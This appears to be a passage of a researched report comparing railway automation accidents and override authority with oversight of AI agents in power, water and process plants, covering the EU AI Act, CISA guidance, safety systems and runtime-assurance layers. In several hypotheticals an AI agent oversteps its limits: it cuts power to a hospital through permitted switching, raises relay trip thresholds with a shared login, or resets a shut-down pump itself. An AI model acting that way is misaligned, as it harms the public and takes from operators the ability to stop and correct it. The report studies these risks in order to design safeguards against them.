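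ATP's limit was too high for that night. Its designers had assumed that a train could slow by at least 1.65 mph every second, but T-111 managed only about 1.1. The formula for stopping distance shows how much that mattered. At 75 mph a train covers 110 feet per second, and the two braking rates equal 2.42 and 1.61 feet per second every second:

as designed: 110² ÷ (2 × 2.42) = 2,500 feet

on the night: 110² ÷ (2 × 1.61) ≈ 3,760 feet

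The train began braking 3,422 feet from the spare train and could not stop in time. From 59 mph, it would have needed only about 2,320 feet and could have stopped at the platform. ATS, a non-vital system, had been supplying the safety margin that ATP lacked on slippery rail. If ATS had been vital, it would have defaulted to a safe speed when it lost contact with the train, and the NTSB concluded that this would probably have prevented the accident.

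#### Who could have stopped the train

To avoid the collision, the train's brakes had to go on about 3,760 feet from the spare train. The train passed that point at roughly 10:36:50, calculated back from its position at the last radio exchange. The controller therefore had about 80 seconds to act after the driver's first report, but only about ten after the second.

On that stretch, ATS could pass new settings to trains only at stations, so he could not lower the train's running speed himself and had to act through the driver. Without permission to drive manually, the driver could stop the train but not slow it down.

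The controller later said he was worried about the speed but did not feel it was enough of an emergency to overrule the automation and "put my job on the line". The notice banning manual driving had not defined an emergency. On earlier occasions he had asked whether to stop a train running at 75 mph, and the answer had been no.

A second controller, who set routes and train speeds, said he had asked the superintendent several times between 10:00 and 10:30 to allow manual driving, and that the superintendent refused each time. The superintendent did not recall the requests but said he would have refused them. The requests were about the overruns in general, and neither controller asked for T-111 to be driven manually.

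In the radio exchanges the NTSB quotes, the driver did not ask to drive manually either; he only reported his speeds. Metrorail's rules allowed any driver to stop a train that seemed in danger, whatever the control centre said. But this driver had been in the job for little more than two months and had probably never gone faster than about 60 mph. The controller's calm replies gave him no reason to think anything was wrong.

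The last exchange also misled the controller, who took "35/35" to mean the train was slowing as it should. It was still doing more than 50 mph. The driver had probably read out the two permitted speeds on his console, as in his first report, rather than the train's actual speed. Officials later worked out the true speed from the times the train entered each track circuit. The control centre's computer recorded those times, so software could have shown the controller a reasonable estimate while the train was moving.

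The NTSB concluded that controllers were responsible for day-to-day train operations but lacked the authority and procedures to carry out that responsibility. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter to Metrorail, the board asked for standard steps for controllers to take at the first sign of an automation failure and clear guidelines on when to stop a train. It also told Metrorail to stop using ATS for safety-critical tasks.

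More authority would not have solved every problem that night. After the collision, a controller tried to cut power to the third rail, but one circuit breaker did not respond to the remote command. Part of the rail beside the wreck stayed live for 43 minutes, which delayed the search for passengers. Staff then cut the power with an emergency switch at the station. They could have used it much earlier, but managers had decided to keep that track live so two more trains could reach the platform.

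### What Washington reserved for manual driving

Within a month of the collision, Metrorail reversed its policy. In bad weather, drivers had to check at every platform that their running speed was no higher than 49 mph. If it was higher, they had to call the control centre, and if they could not get through, they had to stop. Controllers then had to order them to drive manually to the next station.

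Metrorail gave up automatic driving altogether after Fort Totten in 2009. When it prepared to bring it back, its draft plan kept manual driving for several situations, which the WMSC listed in October 2024:

- low adhesion, for instance in severe weather
- work crews on the track
- trains in both directions sharing one track
- trains in pocket tracks, the sidings between running lines
- trains that are not in passenger service
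- movements in yards, and between yards and terminals

Automatic driving had returned by March 2025, when a driver switched out of it near Union Station. The final rules may differ from the draft, but the draft shows that Metrorail no longer expected automation to handle the conditions in which its managers had insisted on using it in 1995.

When rails are slippery, a driver can approach a station slowly and brake early. The NTSB found that this caution had hidden the mismatch between Metrorail's brakes and its ATP for most of the railway's history. An unattended line has no driver to take this care, so in bad weather it needs a lower speed limit that ATP enforces, or at least a controller who can impose one on every train at once, including those between stations.

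### Yokohama: a fault that the equipment reported as normal

On 1 June 2019, an unattended train due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus in Yokohama at 8:15 pm set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at 25 km/h. The crash injured 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

The cause was a single broken wire, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021). One wire set the motors to run outbound, and another set them to run inbound. The outbound wire had rubbed against a steel edge until it broke. If neither wire was live, the equipment controlling the motors kept using the last direction in its memory.

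This behaviour hid the fault for about an hour. The wire broke while the train was travelling outbound, so the train continued correctly to the end of the line. It returned using the inbound wire, which still worked. When it was due to leave Shin-Sugita again, the motors were still set to inbound.

Before departure, the control system ordered the train to run outbound, and the train reported that it was set to do so. That report came from a pair of wires that selected which end of the train was the front, and separate wires controlled the motors. The system had therefore confirmed that its order had arrived but had not checked which way the motors would turn.

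An earlier version of the design would have reported the state of the motor wires. The railway and the manufacturer changed it because trains sometimes move backwards a little to correct their position at a platform. During that movement the motors' direction disagrees with the train's direction of travel, which would have produced an error. The change also removed a check that would probably have revealed the broken wire.

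Two other safeguards did not stop the train. It had a detector for backward movement, but the detector needed a signal from the same motor wires to determine which direction was backward. ATP was also supposed to stop a train that ran too far towards the buffers, but it read the track through an antenna on the car that should have been leading and was now at the rear. The train hit the buffers after moving 24.5 metres, and the antenna would have reached the stopping zone only after 24.59 metres.

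Two controllers were watching all the trains and stations, while a third looked after power and other equipment. They received no alarm before the train left. Their screens first showed trouble when the emergency brake came on, at about the moment of the collision. A passenger then told them over the intercom that the train had run backwards, and station staff called to report injuries. The controllers looked at the platform cameras, saw the train against the buffers and stopped every train on the line.

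They had the power to stop this train too, but hardly any time to use it. It hit the buffers about eight seconds after it started moving. If it could brake about as hard as it accelerated, the brakes had to come on by the halfway point:

acceleration = 6.9² ÷ (2 × 24.5) ≈ 1 metre per second every second

time to halfway = √(2 × 12.25 ÷ 1) ≈ 5 seconds

In those five seconds, a controller would have had to be looking at the right camera, realise that the train was going the wrong way, select the train and send the command. An attendant on board would have had the same five seconds, but would have felt the train move the wrong way and could have had a brake within reach.

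Better equipment could have prevented the accident without either of them. Investigators looked at six other Japanese operators of unattended lines. All six compared several direction signals, including the one at the motor controls, and their trains would not move if the signals disagreed.

The emergency response was quick. Staff boarded the train three minutes after the collision, and ambulances arrived 12 minutes after that. But Shin-Sugita was one of only three staffed stations on the line. At an unstaffed station, passengers would have had to wait for someone to travel to them.

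### L'Enfant Plaza: a train waiting in smoke

Controllers usually have minutes to respond to smoke, but they may have to act without knowing where it is coming from. On 12 January 2015, an electrical fault filled a Metrorail tunnel near L'Enfant Plaza station in Washington with smoke. A train carrying about 380 passengers left the station, entered the smoke and stopped.

The driver told the control centre that the train was filling with smoke and that he needed to return to the station, but controllers had already let the next train into the station behind him. The third rail lost power before he could go back, and his passengers were stuck in the tunnel. Some let themselves out, while others stayed until firefighters reached them more than half an hour later. One passenger died and 91 people were injured.

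The NTSB found that the train would not have become trapped if controllers had followed their own procedure and stopped all trains at the first report of smoke. Instead, Metrorail had routinely used trains carrying passengers to find the source of reported smoke. Controllers could not see into the tunnel, so they relied on drivers to look, which put passengers at risk. Controllers also ran the ventilation fans in a way that failed to clear the smoke around the train.

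This accident supports giving a control centre authority over a whole line, although the centre performed badly. The driver knew he had to get out of the tunnel, but he could not clear the track behind him. Only the controllers could have held the following train at an earlier station.

Someone on board had recognised the danger and asked for the right action. On an unattended train, the control centre would have had to learn the same facts from smoke detectors, cameras and frightened passengers.

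### The Pilbara runaway: remote power without fine control

The BHP ore train that controllers deliberately derailed in 2018 had first stopped on a downhill slope at about 3:40 am on 5 November. A connector between two cars had come apart, cutting communication with the wagons behind it, and the emergency brakes had come on automatically. The train was 2.86 km long, weighed 42,500 tonnes and had a human driver, who was alone on board.

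The electronic brake controls on the affected wagons were designed to shut down after 60 minutes without communication. To keep the train still after that, the driver had to move a brake handle to its emergency position before leaving the cab, but he did not, according to the ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022). He reported the stop, climbed down and began applying handbrakes to the wagons one at a time. When the hour was up, he had not applied enough of them. The brakes on most of the wagons released, and the train rolled away with nobody on board.

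The train travelled more than 90 km in about 40 minutes, an average of around 135 km/h. Controllers finally sent it through a crossover to the neighbouring track. The train derailed, destroying two locomotives, 245 ore cars and 2 km of track, but nobody was hurt.

Forty minutes gave the controllers ample time to decide, but they lacked a better way to stop the train. The ATSB mentions no remote command that would have applied its brakes, and the controllers ended the runaway using the track ahead of the train, which was all they still controlled.

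The control centre's best chance had come earlier, during the hour the train stood still. The driver was relying on memory for a step that other drivers had also missed, and no one was checking. A controller hundreds of kilometres away cannot see a brake handle but can ask the driver about it, and BHP has since introduced a form on which drivers confirm that they have cross-checked their actions with the control centre before they leave the cab. BHP also had to fix the way it introduced new equipment, because it had assessed its electronic brakes as a separate system without working out how they would interact with the rest of the train after a fault like this one.

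### Ordinary delays: the Dutch simulation

In 2026, Lo and colleagues reported a Dutch simulation that looked at routine problems rather than the extreme situations seen in accidents. It was the first in the Netherlands to test how automatic train operation (ATO) affects traffic controllers.

The simulated area ran from Hoofddorp to Weesp and included the busy station at Schiphol Airport. Each of the seven teams had places for two traffic controllers, who set routes and talk to drivers; one network controller, who reroutes and cancels trains; and one driver. Thirteen traffic controllers and six network controllers took part, and a simulation expert filled in when someone was ill.

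In one scenario, three trains entered the area between six and ten minutes late. In the other, police activity held a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed elsewhere. The teams used ordinary trains in the morning and ATO in the afternoon. The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 7 after each run:

| | Late trains, ordinary | Late trains, ATO | Disruption, ordinary | Disruption, ATO |
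|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The increase was statistically significant for the late trains but not for the disruption. Workload stayed near or below the middle of the scale, so the controllers were busier but not overwhelmed.

The extra work came mainly from procedures that did not suit ATO. Dutch traffic controllers normally deal with a late train by changing when its route will be set, without changing the timetable. An ATO train drives to the planned times, so a network controller had to replan its path. The software did not detect conflicts between trains or suggest solutions. Controllers liked the prospect of more predictable trains and more accurate arrival times but did not find this version acceptable for real use.

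The order of the sessions makes the result harder to interpret. Participants said the ATO scenarios were easier because they had already seen them that morning, which suggests the true increase in workload was larger than measured. But the ATO software was new to them, and the simulator had bugs. Only five of the traffic controllers knew the area, and none of the network controllers did. Some ratings were also missing.

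The study has limited bearing on unattended lines because every simulated train had a driver. It also lacked emergencies and performance data, which limits its results for both controllers and drivers. A controller who reports a workload of 4 may have missed something important without realising it.

### How many trains can one controller supervise?

A rough answer starts with how much of a controller's time the trains take up:

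share of time busy = trains × incidents per train-hour × hours per incident

Suppose an unattended train needs a controller's help once every 50 hours, and each incident takes 15 minutes. A controller responsible for 40 trains is then busy 20 per cent of the time (40 trains × 0.02 incidents per hour × 0.25 hours). If incidents occur independently, one in five will begin while the controller is dealing with another.

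But incidents often have a common cause. Metrorail's controllers heard of four or five overruns in the half-hour before the Shady Grove collision, because the same snow was falling on every train. If bad weather makes incidents ten times as frequent, 40 trains need two controllers working without a break, and one controller can supervise only four trains while keeping to the original workload of 20 per cent. An operator has to staff for the worst hours or be able to call in help quickly. Slowing or holding trains also helps, if the controller has the authority to do it.

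Researchers could replace these invented figures with data from the logs of existing unattended lines. For each incident, they would need the time of the first alarm, the time of the first useful command, how many trains the controller was supervising and how many other incidents were open. They would also have to count false alarms, like those that swamped Metrorail's controllers before Fort Totten, as part of the workload. Because the number of trains in service changes during the day, they could use a single line to test whether responses slow down when more trains are running. They would have to allow for crowding, because a full train takes longer to deal with than an empty one.

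Logs contain few serious emergencies, so researchers would have to stage them in experiments. Controllers could supervise 10, 20 or 40 simulated trains through a long, uneventful shift before two trains failed at once. One failure should trigger an alarm, while the other should look normal on the main display, as in Yokohama, with the evidence visible only on a camera. Researchers would measure how long each controller took to notice, whether they sent the command to the right train and whether passengers on the other train got an answer. Self-rated workload would also be useful, but could not replace those measurements.

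Such an experiment would need far more people than the Dutch one. If controllers missed 10 per cent of hidden failures with 20 trains and 30 per cent with 40, researchers would need about 60 controllers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. As in tests of drivers, each controller could face only one surprise.

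## Who may override AI agents in critical infrastructure today

In the uses that power companies described in 2026, AI mostly gave advice and staff decided what to do with it. A few learned controllers (software that has learned from data how to run a process) adjust equipment by themselves, mainly in industrial plants. From December 2027, EU law will require that people be able to stop some of these systems, but it does not specify who may restart them.

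### Advice, approval and direct control

Much of the AI in power grids helps with planning. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for interconnection studies, which check whether the network can take a new power station or data centre. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up parts of the same process, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. Engineers usually have months to find a mistake in such a study.

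Other uses are closer to daily operation. Utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, as Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. A forecast is only advice, but staff rely on it when they choose how many power stations to keep running, so a bad one can leave the grid short of power. The US Department of Energy is also funding tools to support grid operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

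Poor records are holding back wider use of AI. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". Without such records, a utility cannot tell whether an operator was right to overrule the AI.

France's grid operator, RTE, considered early on how much control to give AI. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) proposed an assistant that would filter information and recommend actions, such as rerouting power or drawing on batteries, while operators made the decisions. The paper compared this arrangement with the railway grades of automation and placed it closest to GoA2. Unlike a GoA2 driver, the operator would keep working out solutions instead of mainly supervising. One reason the paper gave for leaving decisions to operators was that the AI of the time could not reason about causes,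 which is a much weaker objection now. It also argued that someone has to answer for decisions about the grid, and that operators who rely on good recommendations lose the skill to manage without them. Better AI does not remove either concern, and may make the loss of skill worse.

In 2016 Google's AI recommended settings for the cooling plant in its data centres, and staff applied them. By 2018 the AI was applying them itself, within limits that the local control system checked, and staff could take back control at any time. In early 2022 the control-systems company Yokogawa and the materials company JSR let a machine-learning controller operate valves on a distillation unit in a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. The plant's owner later adopted it for regular use.

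Deutsche Bahn has used AI in rail control centres to suggest how dispatchers should handle delayed suburban trains around Stuttgart. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* describes AI that measures pressure in the water supply network and AI that predicts sewer overflows. The Commission's examples illustrate how the law applies, so they don't show how widely water companies use such systems.

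| Use | Sector | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnection studies | Power | Advises planners |
| Demand forecasts and maintenance priorities | Power | Advises operating and maintenance staff |
| Real-time operator support, with US government funding | Power | Advises controllers |
| Handling delayed trains, Stuttgart | Rail | Advises dispatchers |
| Google's cooling plant, since 2018 | Data centres | Acts alone within set limits |
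| Distillation unit, Japan | Process plant | Acts alone on certain valves |

None of these systems clearly belongs to a middle category in which the AI carries out an action once a person approves it. But a system that only gives advice can easily move into that category. If an operator can apply its suggestions with a single click, and nearly always does, the click may add little scrutiny.

None of them is a general AI agent in live control of equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, places large language models and agents mostly in business networks, where they sometimes work on data exported from the plant. It describes smaller predictive models closer to the machinery. Some run inside local controllers, where they detect anomalies,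 balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state.

### Protective relays

An agent that did control a grid would work alongside equipment that can override it, much as ATP overrides a train's driver. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line or a machine. When the readings indicate a fault, such as a fallen line, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open and cut the power, without needing anyone's approval. On high-voltage lines the sequence often takes about a tenth of a second, too fast for any controller to take part.

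A common type of relay reacts faster the larger the current. One standard curve is:

time in seconds = *m* × 0.14 ÷ ((*I* ÷ *I*ₛ)^0.02 − 1)

Here *I* is the measured current, *I*ₛ is the current above which the relay starts timing, and *m* is a setting that engineers choose. If *m* is 0.1, the relay trips after about 1 second when *I* is twice *I*ₛ and after 0.3 seconds when *I* is ten times *I*ₛ. Engineers set longer times for relays farther from the fault, so that the nearest breaker opens first and as few customers as possible lose power.

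Many overhead power lines also reconnect automatically after a short pause, because lightning and branches often cause only brief faults. If the fault is still there, the breaker opens again and, after a set number of attempts, stays open until staff intervene. The equipment can therefore restore power as well as cut it, but only for a few tries.

Relays protect equipment and people near it, but in doing so they can interrupt the power supply. On 14 August 2003 a relay in Ohio disconnected a heavily loaded line that had no fault on it. The power moved to other lines, which tripped in turn, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Relays also don't stop an agent from switching off a healthy line. An agent could cut power to a hospital through a series of permitted switching operations without producing any reading that looks like a fault.

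### Safety instrumented systems

Refineries and chemical plants have a closer equivalent of the railway's protection layer, called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, and it shuts down part of the plant when a measurement passes a limit. If an agent keeps filling a tank because the ordinary level gauge has stuck, a separate sensor near the top detects the liquid and the safety system closes the inlet valve, whatever the agent or the operator has ordered.

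IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, covers more of the override question than either of the AI texts discussed below. It normally requires a manual way to trigger the shutdown that does not depend on the safety system's logic. After a shutdown, the equipment must normally stay in its safe state until it is reset. A plant may bypass a safety function, for example during testing, but only with authorisation, other measures to control the risk in the meantime, and a time limit. These requirements include many of the safeguards that were missing or failed in the railway bypass cases.

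The reliability of a safety system depends partly on how often the plant needs it. Suppose the tank's shutdown develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of one in a million hours, and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. On average, a fault has been present for half that interval when staff find it:

chance that it fails when needed ≈ 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

If the ordinary controls overfill the tank once in ten years, the safety system fails to prevent an accident about once in 2,300 years:

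accident rate ≈ 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.00044 per year

Suppose an agent runs the tank close to its limit to save money and triggers the shutdown every month. Almost any hidden fault would then lead to an accident before the next test could reveal it. The accident rate would approach the rate of the faults themselves, about once in 114 years. Accidents would be about 20 times as frequent with the same safety system. A plant that hands control to an agent therefore needs to count how often the agent triggers the shutdown, and treat a rise as a warning even if every shutdown works.

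Separation also depends on who can change the protection. In 2017 intruders installed malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A key switch that should have blocked changes to the controllers' programs had reportedly been left in the position that allowed them. Engineers can often change the settings of modern relays over a network. An agent with the same login could raise the threshold at which a relay trips. A utility that wants its relays to be able to override an agent therefore has to deny the agent access to their settings.

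### The power to stop under Article 14

The EU's AI Act sets the most specific legal duties on human override. Its oversight rules apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk and divide responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the amended text. The provider must supply the system in such a way that "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" can do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to:

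- decide "in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system"
- "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene, or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The deployer chooses those people, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because the controller at Shady Grove had the means to stop the train but not his managers' backing. A power company that punished its controllers for using a stop button it had given them would struggle to show that it met this duty.

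Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, one person can decide alone to override an AI agent in critical infrastructure. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems.

A system can have a working stop button and still lack effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists, which might include the presence of a stop button, to experiments on whether people can oversee a system effectively. Yokohama's controllers had a working stop command, which would have satisfied the checklist, but they would have failed a realistic test of whether they could use it in time.

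These duties do not yet bind anyone who runs infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

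A private power company could therefore install an agent in November 2027 and run it for years outside Article 14. How long depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies that sell AI agents often replace the underlying model, which can alter an agent's behaviour far more than a new control panel would. If replacing the model does not count, the exemption could continue even after the original system has been replaced.

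Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to trains and signalling covered by the EU's rail interoperability rules. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for that equipment.

### When an infrastructure agent counts as high-risk

The Act treats only some AI in infrastructure as high-risk, namely AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the definition as amended in 2026, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, points out that the second criterion can include systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

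That second route matters most for agents. An agent that adjusts a city's pumps to save electricity has no safety purpose. Under a rule the European Union added in 2026, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation is not a safety component. But the next paragraph of the law makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the agent's status depends on whether running the pumps badly would create that danger.

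If an independent safety system would shut the pumps down before a pipe burst, the provider could argue that the agent's failure endangers nobody. The Commission's draft examples lend this argument some support by excluding a tool that predicts maintenance on gas pipelines, partly because "existing safety systems remain independently operational". Better protection around an agent therefore weakens the legal case for also requiring a human stop, whereas railways have kept both ATP and people who can stop the train.

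The draft guidelines would narrow the category further. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, says that the organisation using the AI must also be officially designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same agent could be high-risk at a large water company and outside the rules at a smaller one. According to the briefing, the system must also directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which is hard to reconcile with the second route in the amended definition.

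Some of the examples are difficult to tell apart. The European Commission includes AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdowns, but leaves out AI that detects them for a human operator to check. It also leaves out a system that warns a control centre of a coming outage, reasoning that the system does not act by itself and that a false warning would not cause an outage. That reasoning overlooks missed warnings, which matter because controllers who have come to depend on the system may stop looking for trouble themselves.

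An operator cannot avoid the rules by having a person approve each action. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft treats human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, and that involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

All of this could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The consultation on them closed on 23 June, before the amended definition became law.

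### Guidance from CISA and its partners

The CISA guidance is voluntary, but it deals more directly with agents that control machinery because it covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. It starts from the principle that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

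For ordinary control, the agencies are less strict. They tell operators to "limit active control" by AI "without a human in the loop", but they don't forbid such control. They warn that when AI acts directly, problems can grow before anyone notices. If the AI changes the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds or independent sensor readings that bring a person into the decision. When the AI only makes recommendations, staff can use their existing procedure for approving changes.

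The guidance also says that operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI control if the AI fails, and that every process using AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. It recommends that staff practise the manual skills they would need and check the AI against other evidence, such as separate voltage readings or the sound of a machine. Contracts with suppliers should specify when AI features can be switched off, "with control given to the operator". The guidance usually uses "operator" to mean the company that runs the infrastructure, so it doesn't specify which member of staff should be able to switch the AI off.

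The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI continuous access back in. This would limit an agent's power without relying on anyone's judgement, because the agent could recommend opening a valve but could not open it. Many uses of AI need no more access than this, but a utility loses the protection if it lets an agent act for itself.

The agencies also found that international technical standards for AI were mostly written for office and business computing. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 does mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI products. Article 14 itself has no separate rules for agents.

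Older grid rules define people's authority more clearly. North American reliability standards require certified staff in the posts that run the transmission network in real time. Those staff can issue operating instructions that power stations and other companies must follow, unless compliance would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. The standards were written for human controllers and do not settle whether an AI agent may do the work under a certified person's name.

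### The four powers compared

In the table, "bypass" means disabling protection, as it does on the railways. CISA also uses the word for cutting out the AI and running the plant without it, which here counts as taking over.

| Power | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | CISA guidance, voluntary | IEC 61511, for process plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | People whom the deployer assigns | Calls for safe fallback and points where people can intervene; names no post | The safety system, plus a manual shutdown |
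| Take over | The same people may stop using the AI or reverse its output | The operating company, through manual or conventional control | Left to the plant's ordinary controls |
| Bypass | Article 14 gives no rule | Warns of the risk; names nobody who may approve it | Allowed with authorisation, other safeguards and a time limit |
| Release | Article 14 gives no rule | Names nobody | Normally needs a reset; the plant decides who may perform it |

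The AI texts have their strongest provisions on stopping and taking over, the powers that railways distribute most freely. They largely leave the two riskier powers, bypass and release, to the company. In the railway accidents, though, people often did harm by bypassing protection or releasing a train, as at Wootton Bassett and Kelana Jaya.

Taking over is also harder than Article 14 implies. A person can reverse a recommendation by ignoring it, and some actions by sending the opposite command. But nobody can recall water that has left a treatment works, and restarting a power station can take hours. A person overseeing an agent that acts alone therefore has the most control before it acts, when they can still refuse the action.

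Suppose controllers at a water company halt an agent because it has set the chlorine dose too high, and the safety system then shuts off the dosing pump. Article 14 would support their decision to halt the agent, but it would not specify who has to find the cause, who may reset the pump, or whether the agent may resume with the same instructions. If the agent's login allows it to send the reset command, requiring a reset does not guarantee that a person makes the decision. The company would have to reserve that command for its staff and have the equipment enforce the restriction.

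## Which parts of the railway allocation carry over to AI agents

Suppose an AI agent runs part of a power network, setting the output of power stations and batteries and deciding which lines to connect. The agent corresponds to automatic train operation (ATO) on a railway. A separate layer of equipment that checks the agent's commands and blocks dangerous ones corresponds to automatic train protection (ATP) and the interlocking. The control-room operators correspond to railway controllers.

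The comparison is about authority. A utility can let an agent act only within limits that the agent cannot change, as railways do with ATO, even if the agent can also write software and answer email, which ATO cannot. Railways can tolerate fairly unreliable ATO because ATP catches its worst errors. If the same holds for agents, a utility could safely use one that nobody can fully verify.

### The case for an independent layer

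Control engineers have a general version of this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller is in charge. On a train, these are roughly ATO, the emergency brake and ATP.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this design for vehicles, drones and other machines that use large AI models. The paper argues that the design separates "capability" from "authority". The model can do the difficult work without anyone proving it correct, because it keeps control only while the monitor's conditions hold. The monitor can block or alter a single action, or hand control to the safe controller, which may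 do something as basic as making a drone hover. An AI model may help write the monitor's rules, as long as something other than the model checks them.

David Dalrymple, who directs a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, points out in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025) that tests cover only a tiny fraction of what can happen on a grid, and that fixing one failure can create another. For example, if an AI wrongly shuts down a power station when demand is high, engineers might forbid shutdowns above a certain level of demand. That rule could block an emergency shutdown when the station is faulty. Dalrymple would instead have the AI produce a mathematical proof that its actions keep the network within set limits, and have a separate program check the proof. The proof applies only while the real network matches the mathematical model, so operators would also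 have to monitor whether it does.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the programme aims to use AI safely in areas that now require human oversight, including balancing energy grids. That aim is not evidence that the method works in those areas. ARIA (2025) widened the programme from the control of physical systems to mathematical assurance more generally, including checks on software and hardware. Grid companies seem to want such assurance. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, a project within the programme, the lack of safety guarantees has kept system operators from adopting AI control.

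A layer could also make it easier to replace the agent. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that if the safety case depends only on the layer, a company can retrain or replace the AI without repeating the whole argument. But the paper warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems undermines this benefit. That could happen if engineers used one model's commands to measure how often the layer misses a dangerous one. A new model could make different mistakes, and the old figure would no longer apply.

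On a grid, the layer might look like *TwinGridShield* (2026), a research design in which the agent must submit each command in a fixed format. A simulation of the network calculates the command's effect, and a gate blocks the command if the result would break an operating limit. If the gate cannot check a command, it blocks it or passes it to a person. The simulation always produces the same result for the same inputs, much like ATP's braking calculation.

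Other designs resemble ATP less. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes to cloud computing systems, but the gate's judgement of what a change means is still probabilistic. Although such a gate may catch many mistakes, it lacks the simplicity that justifies letting ATP overrule everyone, so a utility would have to treat it as a second opinion. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a test of AI advice for industrial plants in which an independent program also judges the model's proposals, and states that the test is not a certified protection layer for a plant.

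### The case for approving every action

Tom Alrich, who writes about the security of the North American grid, would not let an agent control the main transmission network at all. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Alrich asks how anyone could be certain that an agent able to cut off a line in an emergency would never do so when there was no emergency. A utility cannot audit a large language model in advance, and the supplier cannot guarantee that a fault, once fixed, will not return in another form. An agent may therefore advise authorised staff, but only they should operate equipment.

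Alrich says the grid needs 100 per cent certainty, but neither its staff nor its relays provide that. The 2003 blackout spread after a relay disconnected a healthy line. A weaker version of the argument is more persuasive. A utility cannot calculate the risk if it has no idea how often an agent will issue dangerous commands. This is true even with a good layer to stop them, because the layer's failures matter more when the agent needs stopping more often.

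*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) builds operator approval into software for a transmission control room. The agent can run studies on a simulated network, but an operator must approve any action with effects beyond the study, and the agent cannot bypass this approval. This suits the way operators already work. Marot and colleagues describe French grid operators testing solutions by hand in a simulator before they act, so an agent could search for solutions and leave the final check to them.

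Approval also slows an agent down. That is sometimes an advantage, since someone may notice a mistake before the agent has repeated it at every substation. But it does not suit frequent adjustments. If an agent proposes new settings for 50 sites every five minutes, it makes 600 proposals an hour, and one operator has six seconds for each:

time per approval = 3,600 seconds ÷ (50 × 12) = 6 seconds

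Nobody can study a network in six seconds. The operator would have to approve whole batches, or click without looking.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) takes a middle position. It would accept more autonomy where people can monitor the AI, interrupt it and take control in time, but would keep high-consequence decisions for people. This is close to railway practice, though the paper does not specify which decisions count as high-consequence.

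### Doubts about the person and the layer

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price doubt that adding a person helps unless lawmakers decide what the person is for. The person needs the power to change the result if the job is to correct errors, but not if it is to take the blame, a role other scholars have called a "liability sponge". The operator with six seconds per approval would be a liability sponge, whatever the job description. The railway evidence suggests that competent staff gradually come to follow automation blindly when it is nearly always right, whereas Alrich dismisses people who follow AI advice this way as naive.

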